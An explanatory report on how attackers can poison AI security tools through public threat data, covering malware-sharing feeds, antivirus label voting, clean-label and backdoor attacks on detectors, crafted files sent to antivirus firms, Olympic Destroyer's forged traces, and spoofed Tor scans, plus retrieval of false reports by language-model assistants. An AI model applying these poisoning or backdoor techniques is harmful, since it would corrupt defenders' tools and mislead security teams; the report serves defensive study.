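# Data poisoning of AI security tools through the threat data attackers publish

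## How attackers' material reaches the models that detect them

Data poisoning means changing what a machine-learning model learns or looks up by placing material in its data. Security software is unusually exposed to it. Many security products now contain a detector, a model that classifies files or events as malicious or benign, and detectors learn from examples of real attacks, which attackers wrote. Defenders collect these examples as part of threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their tools and their infrastructure, shared so that others can defend themselves. Much of this sharing is open to anyone, including attackers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers targeted software that wrote signatures for computer worms.

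### From an attacker's machine to a trained detector

When an attacker builds a new password-stealing program for Windows, a victim may find the file and upload it to a sharing platform, or the attacker may upload it. The best-known is VirusTotal, which Google owns. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, anyone with a browser can submit a file, and more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services then inspect it. VirusTotal sends the results to the submitter and to the examining partners, who use them to improve their own products. Paying customers may receive the file itself. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) notes that malware developers often upload drafts to check whether any engine catches them, and revise until none does.

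The platform then adds the file to a feed, a regularly updated stream that other organisations take in, often automatically. VirusTotal's *File intelligence feed* sends licensed customers a record of every file the service analyses, in a new batch each minute. Van Liebergen and colleagues collected a year of this feed, which contained 328 million reports on 235 million files. In the one month they recorded in full, about a million previously unseen files arrived each day, and roughly half of those were not flagged by any engine. People cannot examine that many files by hand, so most of the later processing is automatic.

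A dataset builder downloads a selection of files and gives each one an antivirus label, a verdict of "malicious" or "benign" from one or more engines. Software then converts each file into features, which are numbers that describe it, such as its size, the Windows functions it imports and how often each byte value occurs. Finally, a training algorithm adjusts the detector so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Severi, Meyer and colleagues describe the same pipeline in *Poisoning static malware classification*, except that the developer's proprietary data is added to the crowdsourced files before training. The attacker needs no access to the developer's systems at any stage.

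Antivirus vendors often rely on crowdsourced feeds for training data, according to *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2019), a conference talk. In *SOREL-20M*, Harang and Rudd (2020) put commercial training sets at tens to hundreds of millions of files. But most of that data is private, and outsiders cannot check what share of it strangers submitted, so it is hard to tell how much commercial detectors depend on this route.

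### How votes become a label

The engines on a sharing platform often disagree. *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (Abrams, 2017) gives the example of rabbit.exe, a prank program that displays a message box and shouts an embarrassing sentence through the computer's speakers. Of 36 engines, 16 flagged it. Some of the 16 called it a trojan, and 12 used the word "joke".

A dataset builder has to turn such a split into one label, usually by setting a threshold *t* and counting the file as malicious if at least *t* engines flag it. The rabbit is malware at *t* = 1 or *t* = 5, but benign if the threshold is half of the engines. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their labelling, 82 used a threshold, and 50 of those set it at a single engine, which Zhu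 and colleagues consider a poor choice.

Engines also change their verdicts. The same researchers had 65 engines rescan 14,423 files every day for about a year, and more than half of the changes reversed the next day. A sensible threshold keeps most of these brief changes from affecting a file's label, but 104 of the 115 papers used a single snapshot of the verdicts and made no allowance for change. The engines are not independent either. Some groups gave nearly identical verdicts, and some engines appeared to follow others, so ten detections may reflect far fewer than ten separate judgements. The best threshold also changes over time. *Maat* (2020), a study of hand-labelled Android apps, found that the accuracy of fixed thresholds changed noticeably within four months.

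The public datasets that researchers train on depend on these votes to different degrees. EMBER depends on them completely. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, labelled a Windows program benign if no vendor on VirusTotal detected it and malicious if more than 40 did. They concede that this makes the dataset relatively "easy", since a disputed file can receive neither label. For its successor, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, rescanned any apparently benign file at least 30 days after its first submission. They labelled a file benign if it still had no detections and malicious if at least five engines without known business or data-sharing ties flagged it, and they discarded the rest. In 6,315 cases, no engine detected a file at first, but enough did later to label it malicious. Labelling on the first day would have recorded all of these as benign.

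SOREL-20M is a set of nearly 20 million Windows files from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs. Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) describes each label as an aggregate of external and internal Sophos sources, and the number of antivirus engine detections is in a separate column. Antivirus judgements probably influence the labels, but the labels do not come from a published vote-counting rule.

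Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues built the *BODMAS* dataset from 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign files in a security company's database. They took most of the family labels, which name the malware lineage a file belongs to, from antivirus verdicts, and analysts labelled about 1% by hand. Their description of the dataset gives no explicit rule for labelling a file as malicious or benign.

Published labels stay in use for a long time, so an error in them can outlast the engine version that caused it by years. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, still trains all its models on EMBER data from 2017. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) uses the labels of EMBER2024 and BODMAS as released.

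### Why defenders cannot leave hostile data out

Developers of a malware detector cannot prevent poisoning by training only on data from trustworthy people, because the detector must learn from malware and only attackers make malware. They could conceivably restrict the benign software in the training data to trustworthy sources.

Old malware is a weak substitute for recent malware when training a detector. Yang and colleagues trained a detector on about one month of BODMAS files and tested it on each of the following twelve months. In the first of those months, October 2019, it missed 3.39% of the malware from families in its training data and 43.04% of the malware from new families. They also retrained an older detector, built on EMBER, each month by adding a newly labelled 1% of the previous month's files. Its F1 score (a measure that combines the share of malware caught with the share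 of alarms that are correct) stayed above 97%, but without new files it fell to about 92% in the worst month. A defender who waits a year for every file's reputation to settle therefore misses more attacks.

A large vendor could try to rely only on files from its own customers' machines. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared the public feed with one vendor's records of such files from tens of millions of devices. Over one month, the vendor's records covered 17 times as many files, but the feed held nearly eight times as much detected malware. The malware in the vendor's records also comes from attackers, but it reaches the vendor through customers' machines.

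An attacker's authorship is a poor test of whether a sample is poisoned. Detectors must be trained on ordinary trojans with correct labels, and Severi and colleagues point out that harmless programs can carry a poisoning attack. A filter that removed everything attackers wrote would discard the trojans and could easily let the doctored harmless programs through.

### Where an indicator goes, and where a report goes

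Besides files, defenders exchange indicators, which are technical traces of an attack such as an IP address, a domain or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Abrams describes the case of Maryhill Manor, a legitimate health care facility whose website was compromised several times. Scanning companies listed the site as unsafe, and at various times between one and six products on VirusTotal flagged it. When a contributor blocklists a web address, VirusTotal shows the change at once. VirusTotal also has a feed for IP addresses, the *IP intelligence feed*, similar to the one for files. An organisation that loads lists of this kind into its firewall will then refuse connections to the listed addresses, possibly without anyone having looked at them. Removal is slower, and Abrams warns that scanners can take a long time to clear a site. Nobody in this case was trying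 to mislead the scanners, but an indicator planted deliberately would spread in the same way.

A written report can reach a language model through training or retrieval. Suppose someone publishes an account of a hacking campaign, naming the group, its tools and its servers. A developer may collect the page with millions of others and train a model on them, which leaves traces of the account in the model's parameters. In retrieval, a security team keeps the report in a searchable collection. When an analyst asks the team's AI assistant about the group, software finds the relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, without training the model on them. Less formal text can reach models in the same ways. VirusTotal's users, for example, can comment on files and vote on them, and VirusTotal weights each vote by the voter's reputation.

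Attackers' material can therefore reach AI security tools through four channels, and it can affect them either during model training or during use.

| Channel | What the attacker can supply | Effect through training | Effect during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Files, malicious or harmless | A detector learns from their features | Ordinary scanning only |
| Labels | Files that draw a wrong verdict from antivirus engines | A detector learns the wrong answer | A person or program trusts the wrong verdict |
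| Indicators | Activity that gets an address, domain or hash listed | A model may learn from the listed items | A blocklist blocks the wrong thing |
| Text | Reports, comments, posts | A language model absorbs false statements | Retrieval puts false statements in front of the model |

A false report in a retrieval collection can affect the next question asked, and its influence on new answers ends once somebody deletes it. A poisoned training file has no effect until the next round of training, when it is mixed with perhaps millions of others. Deleting the file after that does not change the trained model, so the owner must retrain the model or repair it some other way.

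### Four terms, with fruit

NIST defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage. Here the word also covers the poisoning of material that a model retrieves. The differences between kinds of poisoning are easiest to see in an example that doesn't involve malware, such as a program that learns to tell apples from pears using photographs the public sends in.

In the general case of poisoning, a prankster submits photographs of green apples captioned "pear", and a program trained on them becomes worse at recognising green apples. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the prankster supplied.

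In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies training samples but does not control their labels. For example, a prankster could send an image-recognition program's staff photos of real but unusually round pears. The staff would correctly label them as pears, but the program could learn to mistake some round apples for pears. NIST considers this a realistic model for malware, where attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms but antivirus signatures or other outside methods assign the labels. Clean-label backdoors are harder to carry out because they usually need more poisoned samples than attacks that can falsify labels.

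In label spoofing, an attacker alters a file slightly so that antivirus engines give it the wrong label. Every training set that copies the engines' labels inherits the mistake. Models then learn the wrong label from a file that is otherwise almost unchanged.

A backdoor is an association that a model learns with a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. Suppose the prankster photographs many real pears on a blue plate. The program later calls an apple on a blue plate a pear, but still sorts apples on other plates correctly. This backdoor is also a clean-label attack, because every caption was true.

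### Why a good average can hide a failure

Two rates describe most detectors. The true positive rate is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. On a test set of 10,000 malicious and 90,000 benign files, a detector that flags 9,500 of the malicious files and 90 of the benign ones has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It classifies 99,410 of the 100,000 files correctly, an accuracy of 99.41%.

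The false positive rate has to be very low because benign files are so common. At 0.1%, a company that scans a million benign files a day still gets a thousand false alarms. Yang and colleagues tuned their detectors to that 0.1% limit.

Suppose an attacker poisons the training data so that the detector misses one malware family. The family has 20 files in the test set, and the detector used to catch 19 of them but now catches none. The attack success rate, which is the share of targeted files that the detector gets wrong in the intended way, is 100%. The defender sees the true positive rate fall from 95% to 94.81% and accuracy fall from 99.41% to 99.39%, with no change in the false positive rate. Nobody would investigate a change that small. In the year of BODMAS tests, the share of malware that the newly trained detector missed ranged from 1.71% to 7.23% depending on the month, without any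 poisoning. A backdoor is even harder to notice, because an ordinary test set probably contains no file with the trigger, so the scores may not change at all.

NIST also distinguishes between broad and narrow damage. Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in standard metrics, whereas targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Laboratory results are consistent with this distinction. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used label spoofing on eight kinds of detector that they trained themselves. On average, the poisoned detectors misclassified about 92% of the chosen targets, while the largest average drop in F1 on clean test files was 0.15 percentage points. They did not test whether any deployed detector had learned from files with spoofed labels.

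## Crafted files sent to antivirus companies, 2013 to 2020

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented attack on a security company through its incoming data hit Microsoft in March 2013. Two Microsoft antivirus researchers described it that October at Virus Bulletin, an industry conference in Berlin. The summary of their talk, *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013), lists three harmless programs that Microsoft's products flagged as malware on 7 March: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a small utility called File Scout. The mistakes affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours.

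### What Microsoft found

Microsoft's systems processed most new files without human help. They collected samples from customers and other companies, analysed them, and classified them using the results along with other vendors' verdicts. For files classified as malicious, they generated a signature, a pattern that an antivirus engine uses to recognise a file. The day before the false alarms, someone had fed these systems hundreds of clean programs containing fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and its competitors used to recognise malware. The systems classified the programs as disguised malware and generated signatures for them. Because the programs were mostly ordinary clean code, the signatures also matched genuine software on customers' machines.

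The slides for the talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), describe two waves of files. About 300 altered clean files arrived between 6 March and 12 April. About 2,000 junk files, apparently built to find out what would trigger a detection, followed from 29 April until the talk. The sender submitted both kinds anonymously through VirusTotal, and Microsoft had never seen any of them in real use. Many vendors nevertheless passed them on to one another and wrote detections for them. A copied signature led a partner company to raise a false alarm of its own, and one of the junk files nearly caused another at Microsoft.

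Batchelder and Jia assumed that the sender was probing for weaknesses, first in the automation and then in the signatures. They warned of a further stage, in which someone would craft a file to make a chosen vendor block a chosen program. To see whether this had already happened, they searched the previous three months and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. They also looked for faked telemetry (false reports that appear to come from customers' machines) among the roughly one in 100,000 machines that used the sender's anonymity network, but found none.

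Two of the crafted files spread beyond the vendors. In August they turned up in the test set of AV-Test, a German laboratory that grades antivirus products. Andreas Marx of AV-Test investigated and described a loop in which vendors give samples to aggregators, which share them with testers and other vendors. Testers check the samples but ultimately trust the vendors. A product that correctly ignored the two files could have lost marks for missing malware, so the test gave every vendor a reason to flag them.

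Microsoft's software then tried to recognise altered clean files and wrote only narrow signatures for them. Microsoft also replaced a weak type of signature with one that required a cryptographic hash match, and began monitoring telemetry for anomalies. Its automated rules stopped giving "credit" for detections, which presumably means that another vendor's detection no longer counted towards Microsoft's own verdict. Companies that shared samples had to attest where they had got them, an early form of the provenance records that others have since proposed for training data. Microsoft could have used these attestations to treat a file from an anonymous upload differently from one found on an infected computer.

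This is the clearest public evidence that hostile samples can corrupt a security product through its data supply. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because Batchelder and Jia describe automated classification and signature writing and do not report that a trained model learned anything from the crafted files. The damage they document came from bad signatures, which Microsoft could withdraw in hours. A model trained on the same files would have been harder to correct.

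### Why one company's mistake spreads

By 2013 the antivirus industry had known for several years that companies copy each other's verdicts. In 2009 a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to add a false detection for it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky then ran a larger version of the test for journalists visiting Moscow in January 2010. According to Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing*, the company made 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 again over several days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files.

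The figure of 14 is a maximum. ESET, a Slovak antivirus company whose own product had not flagged the files, objected in *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors had flagged only one or two of them. Kaspersky conceded that aggressive heuristics, rules that flag whatever looks unusual, had probably caused some of the detections. It gave no separate result for the ten files without a fake detection, which could have shown how many. Still, heuristics alone are unlikely to explain why all ten files with a fake detection were flagged elsewhere so quickly. The two companies soon settled their quarrel, and in Kaspersky's *Cascading false positives* an analyst from each agreed that false verdicts pass from vendor to vendor and distort comparative tests.

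Kaspersky blamed antivirus tests for the copying. A tester with hundreds of thousands of samples cannot examine them all, so it relies on the reputation of the source and on what several scanners report. A vendor that does not flag what its competitors flag looks bad, even if the file is clean.

Antivirus products can wrongly flag a clean file even when nobody has planted a false verdict. Boris Sharov, the head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about sending a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and explaining that they were clean. Seven products flagged them straight away, and half of the products did a week later, although Dr.Web never had. Sharov was recalling an experiment from more than three years earlier and offered no published data, so this is much weaker evidence than Kaspersky's.

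Copying has a reasonable defence too. No company can study every new file itself, and a competitor's verdict is often right. TechTarget's *New VirusTotal hash causes drop in antivirus detection rates* describes a case from November 2018 in which copying probably helped. Trisis is malware that attackers had used the year before against an industrial control system in Saudi Arabia. Someone compiled it again, changing nothing except the time of compilation, and uploaded the result. The file now had a new hash, and only 10 of 68 engines flagged it at first. A few hours later 27 did. K. Reid Wightman, an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, explained that once one major engine catches a new version, the others notice and add its hash to their own lists. (TechTarget names Wightman as the uploader, although Wightman's own post says only that "someone" did it.)

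Nothing suggests the uploader wanted to influence anyone's training data, but a dataset builder who required 20 detections would have labelled the file benign at first and malicious a few hours later. The count would have met EMBER2024's minimum of five detections both times. Brandon Levene of Chronicle, then VirusTotal's parent company, replied that the engines on VirusTotal are not full commercial products and that most of them would catch such a file when it ran. That would protect customers, but a dataset built from VirusTotal verdicts could still mislabel the file.

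AV-Comparatives (2025), an Austrian testing laboratory, reports that vendors still dispute its false-alarm findings by arguing that a file must be malware because other vendors on a multi-scanner flag it, a "copycat behaviour we increasingly observe". The older incidents show only that a wrong verdict can spread widely once it exists. Researchers have since shown in the laboratory that an attacker can deliberately change antivirus verdicts.

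### Who sent the files

Other companies also received crafted files, some before Microsoft did. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) described how his company's systems wrongly flagged three legitimate programs in November 2012: the client for the gaming platform Steam, a game centre from the Russian internet company Mail.ru, and the Chinese messaging program QQ. Over the preceding several months, the company had received several dozen slightly altered copies of these programs with malicious code added. Its systems judged the copies malicious and stored them. The false alarms began only when the publishers released updates that resembled the stored copies closely enough for the system to flag them.

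The bad data therefore sat in the database for some time before it did any harm. When such a failure appears, investigators may have little reason to look at a file that arrived months earlier.

Two other antivirus companies gave accounts to Reuters in April 2015. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, AVG's former chief technology officer, recalled waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years, ending in early 2013. They stopped after AVG set up filters and improved its detection engine. Employees at Avast found a large range of doctored network drivers, duplicated for different language versions. Ondrej Vlcek, Avast's chief operating officer, suspected well-equipped malware writers who "wanted to have some fun" at the industry's expense.

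Reuters published these accounts that August alongside a much more serious allegation, in a story that iTnews ran in Australia as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. Two anonymous former Kaspersky employees said the company had itself tricked competitors into flagging clean files, on and off for more than ten years and most actively between 2009 and 2013. They said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller competitors for copying the company's work. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets.

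In its official statement, Kaspersky (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment with harmless files, which it had made public. When Reuters followed up later that month with emails from anonymous sources, Kaspersky (2015) replied that the emails might not be legitimate and repeated its denial.

The public evidence does not establish whether Kaspersky deliberately attacked its competitors. The former employees claimed inside knowledge, and their account of the motive fits Kaspersky's public complaints in 2010 about copying. But they declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence tying Kaspersky to the printer case. Sharov, who runs a competitor and had little reason to protect Kaspersky, was not convinced that it had deliberately attacked anyone. The 2010 experiment adds little to the case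 against Kaspersky, because the company used its own name and its own false verdicts, then gave the samples to journalists.

Nobody else has identified the sender either. Vendors discussed the attacks at a private meeting during the Berlin conference in October 2013. According to Eugene Kaspersky, some attendees thought another antivirus company might be responsible, while others thought it might be a powerful attacker who wanted to learn how to get malware past the main products. Batchelder had told Microsoft's team not to look for a culprit, arguing that the real problem was an industry whose "systems were based on trust".

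Somebody certainly meant to manipulate the scanners, because fragments of several companies' detection patterns do not end up in printer software by accident. The purpose is much less certain, since the sender could have been a competitor trying to embarrass Microsoft, a criminal testing its defences or a bored expert.

### Forged evidence in Olympic Destroyer

The intent is clearer in an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. On 9 February, around the time of the opening ceremony, malware now called Olympic Destroyer shut down display monitors, Wi-Fi and the Games' website. Security companies tried to work out who had written it and found clues in the code to several possible authors.

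The company Intezer used its own malware-comparison software and reported links to Chinese hacking groups. Cisco Talos' *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* reviews these and other clues and finds most of them weak. Intezer had found that 18.5% of the code matched a tool used by one of the Chinese groups, but that tool was based on a freely available password-stealing program. The method of wiping files resembled that of Lazarus, a group widely linked to North Korea, but public reports had already described Lazarus's method. Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and warned against attributing attacks based on software alone.

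Kaspersky's evidence looked much stronger. Its automated similarity system compared traces left by the tools used to build the malware with those in the company's collection. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* reports a 100% match with known Lazarus files and no overlap with any other file, clean or malicious. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, the researchers preliminarily concluded from this and other similarities that Lazarus was responsible.

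Some researchers doubted that Lazarus was responsible. The group had no obvious motive, the malware did not fit its usual methods, and the sister of North Korea's leader had attended the opening ceremony. When the researchers checked each feature by hand, they found that the traces did not match the code they were attached to. Kaspersky later concluded in a technical analysis that the attackers had deliberately copied the traces from Lazarus malware.

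In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over a series of attacks. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* lists Olympic Destroyer among the attacks and reports that it disrupted thousands of computers. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, the indictment alleges that the hackers designed the code to look like the work of Lazarus. An indictment is an accusation, but together with Kaspersky's technical finding it makes the evidence of intent stronger for Olympic Destroyer than for any other incident here.

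Olympic Destroyer was probably not a case of poisoning, though. Its forged traces produced a false match against sound data, and no company has reported that the traces changed a model or a database. They could have done so if analysts had accepted the match and filed the malware under Lazarus, since later comparisons would then have relied on a false example. Kaspersky avoided this because people spent time on a single famous file. A less famous file with a perfect match is unlikely to receive the same attention.

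### A poisoning incident with no measured damage

Anyone looking for a real attack on a malware model's training data is likely to find "VirusTotal Poisoning", an entry in *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE. The catalogue classes it as an incident rather than an exercise by researchers.

McAfee's Advanced Threat Research team noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). The team found that someone had submitted many samples of it to a sharing platform within a short time. The samples all had the same compilation time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The team concluded that someone had used a tool to generate mutated variants of one real sample. According to one part of the entry, most of the variants would not run; according to another,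 they were "not always" executable. Several vendors still classified them as part of the ransomware family.

According to the entry's final step, the variants "poisoned the dataset the ML model(s) use" to recognise the family. An early draft, MITRE's *added VirusTotal case-study*, describes the models themselves as poisoned, credits the report to Christiaan Beek of McAfee and gives the source as "None". On 3 December 2020, the GitHub user keithmanville (2020) committed another version, also titled *added VirusTotal case-study*, that describes the dataset as poisoned. A poisoned dataset does not always affect the model, because a vendor can discard bad samples before training or train on them with no noticeable effect.

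The current entry lists the actor as unknown, dates the incident only to 2020 and cites no references. It does not name the ransomware family or the vendors, or give the number of variants. Most importantly, it contains no measurement of damage to any model, and neither does a later copy in another database, AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023).

It is unclear whether training on the variants would have made a detector worse or better. They came from real ransomware, so assigning them to that family was less clearly wrong than calling printer software a trojan. A model trained on hundreds of broken copies might learn features that working ransomware lacks, or give too much weight to one family. It might also get slightly better at recognising altered versions, since developers sometimes add modified copies to training data for that purpose. To find out, a vendor would have to train the same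 detector with and without the variants and compare the two on working samples of the family and on clean files. No results from such a test are public.

The uploader's purpose is also unclear. They may have wanted to corrupt training data, but testing whether mutated ransomware could evade the engines would have left much the same evidence. The entry does support the narrower claim that an outsider could place a batch of artificial samples on a sharing platform and have several vendors accept them as real malware.

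The public incidents may also be unrepresentative of what such files do. Microsoft learned of its false alarms quickly because customers called to complain that their printer software had been quarantined. If crafted files had instead caused a detector to miss one kind of malware, customers would not have called to report it. The lack of confirmed cases of this kind is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

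## False indicators: the Tor scans of 2024 and how indicators spread

An attacker can also spread a false indicator without creating a file. In October 2024 someone made Tor servers appear to be attacking strangers across the internet. Tor hides its users' identities by passing their encrypted traffic through a chain of volunteers' servers, called relays. Only the last one, the exit relay, contacts ordinary websites. Other relays have no reason to contact random machines, and neither do the directory authorities, the few servers that keep the list of relays. But *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), by the Tor Project's community team lead, reports that on 20 October the directory authorities began to receive complaints about port scanning, which means testing other people's computers to see which accept connections.

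### Why an opening packet does not prove its sender

Data crosses the internet in packets, and the sending computer labels each one with a destination address and a return address. Routers need only the destination address to deliver a packet, so a packet with a false return address still arrives. Network operators are supposed to block packets that their customers send under addresses that aren't theirs, but some still ignore this advice, which dates from 1998. The filtering has to happen before a forged packet reaches a large carrier, because large carriers legitimately handle traffic from everywhere.

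To open most connections, one computer sends a request, the other replies, and the first confirms that it received the reply. If the sender forged its address, the reply goes to the real owner of that address, so the forger normally cannot complete the exchange. A completed connection is good evidence of where traffic came from, but a request alone is very weak evidence.

Pierre Bourdon, a relay operator who blogs as delroth (2024), worked this out in the early hours of 29 October. The hosting company Hetzner had forwarded a complaint listing connection attempts from Bourdon's server to a stranger's network. Bourdon searched the server for an hour or two and found no sign of malware, but saw that it was receiving refusals of connection requests it had never sent. Two more of Bourdon's relays, in other countries and with other providers, were receiving them too.

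Someone who scans from a forged address never receives the replies, so they learn nothing about the computers they scan. Bourdon thought the activity had gone on too long to be the result of a mistyped address in a scanner's settings. The more likely aim was to provoke complaints. Another operator, Enkidu-6, reported in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* (2024) that of their 11 addresses at Hetzner, only the three that ran relays drew complaints. Enkidu-6 suspected that someone wanted to get Tor's addresses onto blocklists, and the Tor Project came to the same view. The motive is still an inference, but an accident seems unlikely to have singled out Tor servers so precisely.

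### What the complaints did

Many networks run software that detects apparent scans and automatically sends a complaint to the company hosting the source address. Much of the reporting in this case came from one security firm. After the worst was over, a relay operator received one of the firm's complaints about nine connection attempts in two days.

Hosting companies reacted very differently. Hetzner passed complaints on and asked customers to check their servers. Vultr closed one operator's four tickets without further action, according to a post in the forum thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* (2024). Some other hosts shut relays down or blocked the directory authorities. A relay that cannot reach most of the authorities drops out of the network, even if nobody has complained about it. The owner of four relays switched them all off for fear of losing the account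 and the other servers on it, according to *Hetzner abuse complaints on port 22* (2024).

gus described the overall damage as limited, with a few relays temporarily offline and no effect on Tor's users. Several operators thought this understated the problem. In the mailing-list thread that followed an announcement by gus (2024), in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, one of them pointed out that most relay operators were not on the list and asked how many relays had really gone dark. Nobody gave a figure. An operator called marie had lost ten servers at the host IONOS, and only two had come back, although marie thought that running 13 of the host's cheapest servers might itself have looked like abuse. Another operator's host had shut down a relay without any notice.

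The accounts also leave out how many blocklists added the relays' addresses and how long the addresses stayed listed. The accounts do establish that false evidence of scanning circulated and that hosting companies acted on it.

### The shutdown, and the operators who still saw packets

The owner of a forged address cannot trace the packets, because the replies come from the computers that received them and do not show the true source. Networks along the route have to look for the point where the packets entered. Andrew Morris of GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, publicly advised hosts to ignore the complaints about a list of Tor addresses. In a post quoted in *Someone is attacking Tor right now*, Morris also described working with partners to triangulate the traffic's origin. On 7 November gus announced that the source had been identified and shut down, with help from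 Morris and anonymous contributors.

The Tor Project did not name the source or explain how the investigators had found it. Operators asked for both, partly so they could recognise the same attacker if the scans resumed.

Some operators also doubted that the scans had stopped. One reported in the mailing-list thread that forged packets kept arriving after the announcement until 9 November, and that complaints continued until 12 November. Roger Dingledine, a co-founder of Tor, saw three possible explanations. The shutdown might have worked for only some addresses, which he thought unlikely. The attacker might have moved to a new host, or somebody else might have copied the idea. Or the operator might have misread harmless traffic, which Dingledine hoped was the case but the operator denied.

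Other reports are harder to interpret. A second operator counted suspicious replies on a relay that had started up only after the announcement. But ten genuine relays used the same port, and another participant noted that their ordinary replies could have raised the count. Late complaints are even weaker evidence, because hosts were still working through a backlog. The main source probably went offline on 7 November, and some forged traffic may well have continued for a couple of days.

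The security firm behind many of the complaints later wrote that the experience had shown "the need for a swift way to identify spoofed IPs". Carlo P. (2024) quoted this passage to the other operators.

The Tor scans corrupted indicators, but nobody has shown that they corrupted an AI model, and none of the operators or investigators mentions a machine-learning system that trained on the complaints. The case matters for such systems because a model could have learned the reputation of internet addresses from the complaining networks' logs, which had no obvious sign of error. Those networks had really received the packets, and their logs were accurate except for the sender.

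### Following marked indicators from company to company

Nobody recorded how the false Tor evidence spread between organisations. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spread in an experiment, reported in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*. They wrote harmless programs that imitated simple spying software and submitted them to 30 security services: antivirus companies, threat-intelligence platforms and sandboxes, which run suspicious files on isolated computers to see what the files do.

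When run, each program contacted a unique internet name under a domain the researchers owned. The name recorded which service had received the program and roughly what kind of machine was running it. The program also left a marked copy of itself. If another company ran the copy, the name it contacted included the history of the earlier run. The researchers could therefore tell whether a company had received the file itself or had only looked up a name that someone else had extracted from it.

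The researchers followed the programs through four stages: submission, extraction of indicators, sharing and disruption. About two thirds of the 30 services analysed the program, nearly always starting within half an hour. Only 17% shared what they had extracted, and the researchers could connect only two of the 30 to a later domain suspension.

Indicators spread much more widely than files. Several antivirus and sandbox companies shared domain names but not the programs that had produced them. When the most active platforms shared a domain name, it could attract more than 100 lookups a day for the first week, over 20 times the number of program runs in the same period. Many of the organisations that received an indicator therefore could not examine the file behind it.

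Blocking was often quick. Some services that translate domain names into addresses blocked the researchers' domains within a day, and in one case within about an hour. Domain registrars took eight to eleven days to suspend them. Galloway and colleagues traced one suspension. A threat-intelligence platform received the program, another organisation ran a copy some hours later, and then a further copy came back to the platform. The domain later appeared on a blocklist, and the registrar publicly cited the listing as its reason for the suspension.

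The researchers' domain had never harmed anyone, but the companies had reasonable grounds to suspect it because the program that contacted it was built to look malicious. The study did not test how easily the companies make mistakes. Still, the registrar acted on a listing several steps removed from the original file. If the first judgement in such a chain is wrong, the later steps may not correct it.

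VirusTotal's engines also flagged the researchers' program far more often than its indicators. On average, 27.5 engines flagged the program, but only about three flagged the web address it contacted and about one flagged the domain. The number of detections for a web address had no statistically meaningful relationship with whether anyone later blocked or suspended its domain. Defenders who use that number to judge how dangerous a domain is may therefore learn little about how other defenders responded to it.

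In another test, they put WinRAR, a common and legitimate file-compression program, inside a kind of wrapper that malware often uses. Between 31 and 40 of 72 engines flagged the result. The wrapper also sent out a network signal, which may have contributed to the detections. Dozens of detections can therefore reflect the same superficial feature.

The study found four central services that collected and redistributed most of the shared material. Galloway and colleagues warn that other companies' dependence on these services creates bottlenecks and possible single points of failure. One antivirus company waited about two days before passing files to a central service, and activity then rose sharply. The researchers also criticise services that examine a file but not the further files it leaves behind, and analysis machines so uniform that malware can recognise them. Over 90 days they found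 874 files on VirusTotal that appeared to check for such machines. This is evasion rather than poisoning, but it also affects training data because the malware that hides best leaves the fewest indicators.

All 30 services were free, and paid ones may share less. The researchers had to infer the identities of many of the companies that ran their programs, so their map of the sharing network is approximate. They also withheld the companies' names, so customers cannot use the results to find out which products depend on which suppliers.

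### Why absence from other feeds means little

A defender who doubts an indicator will naturally look for it in other feeds. This check works only if true indicators appear in several feeds, and most do not. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses over almost eight months, grouping them by what each was supposed to list, such as scanners or senders of spam. Of the addresses listed as scanners, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses listed for guessing passwords and over 97% in the remaining categories. Data from the same feeds two years earlier gave similar results.

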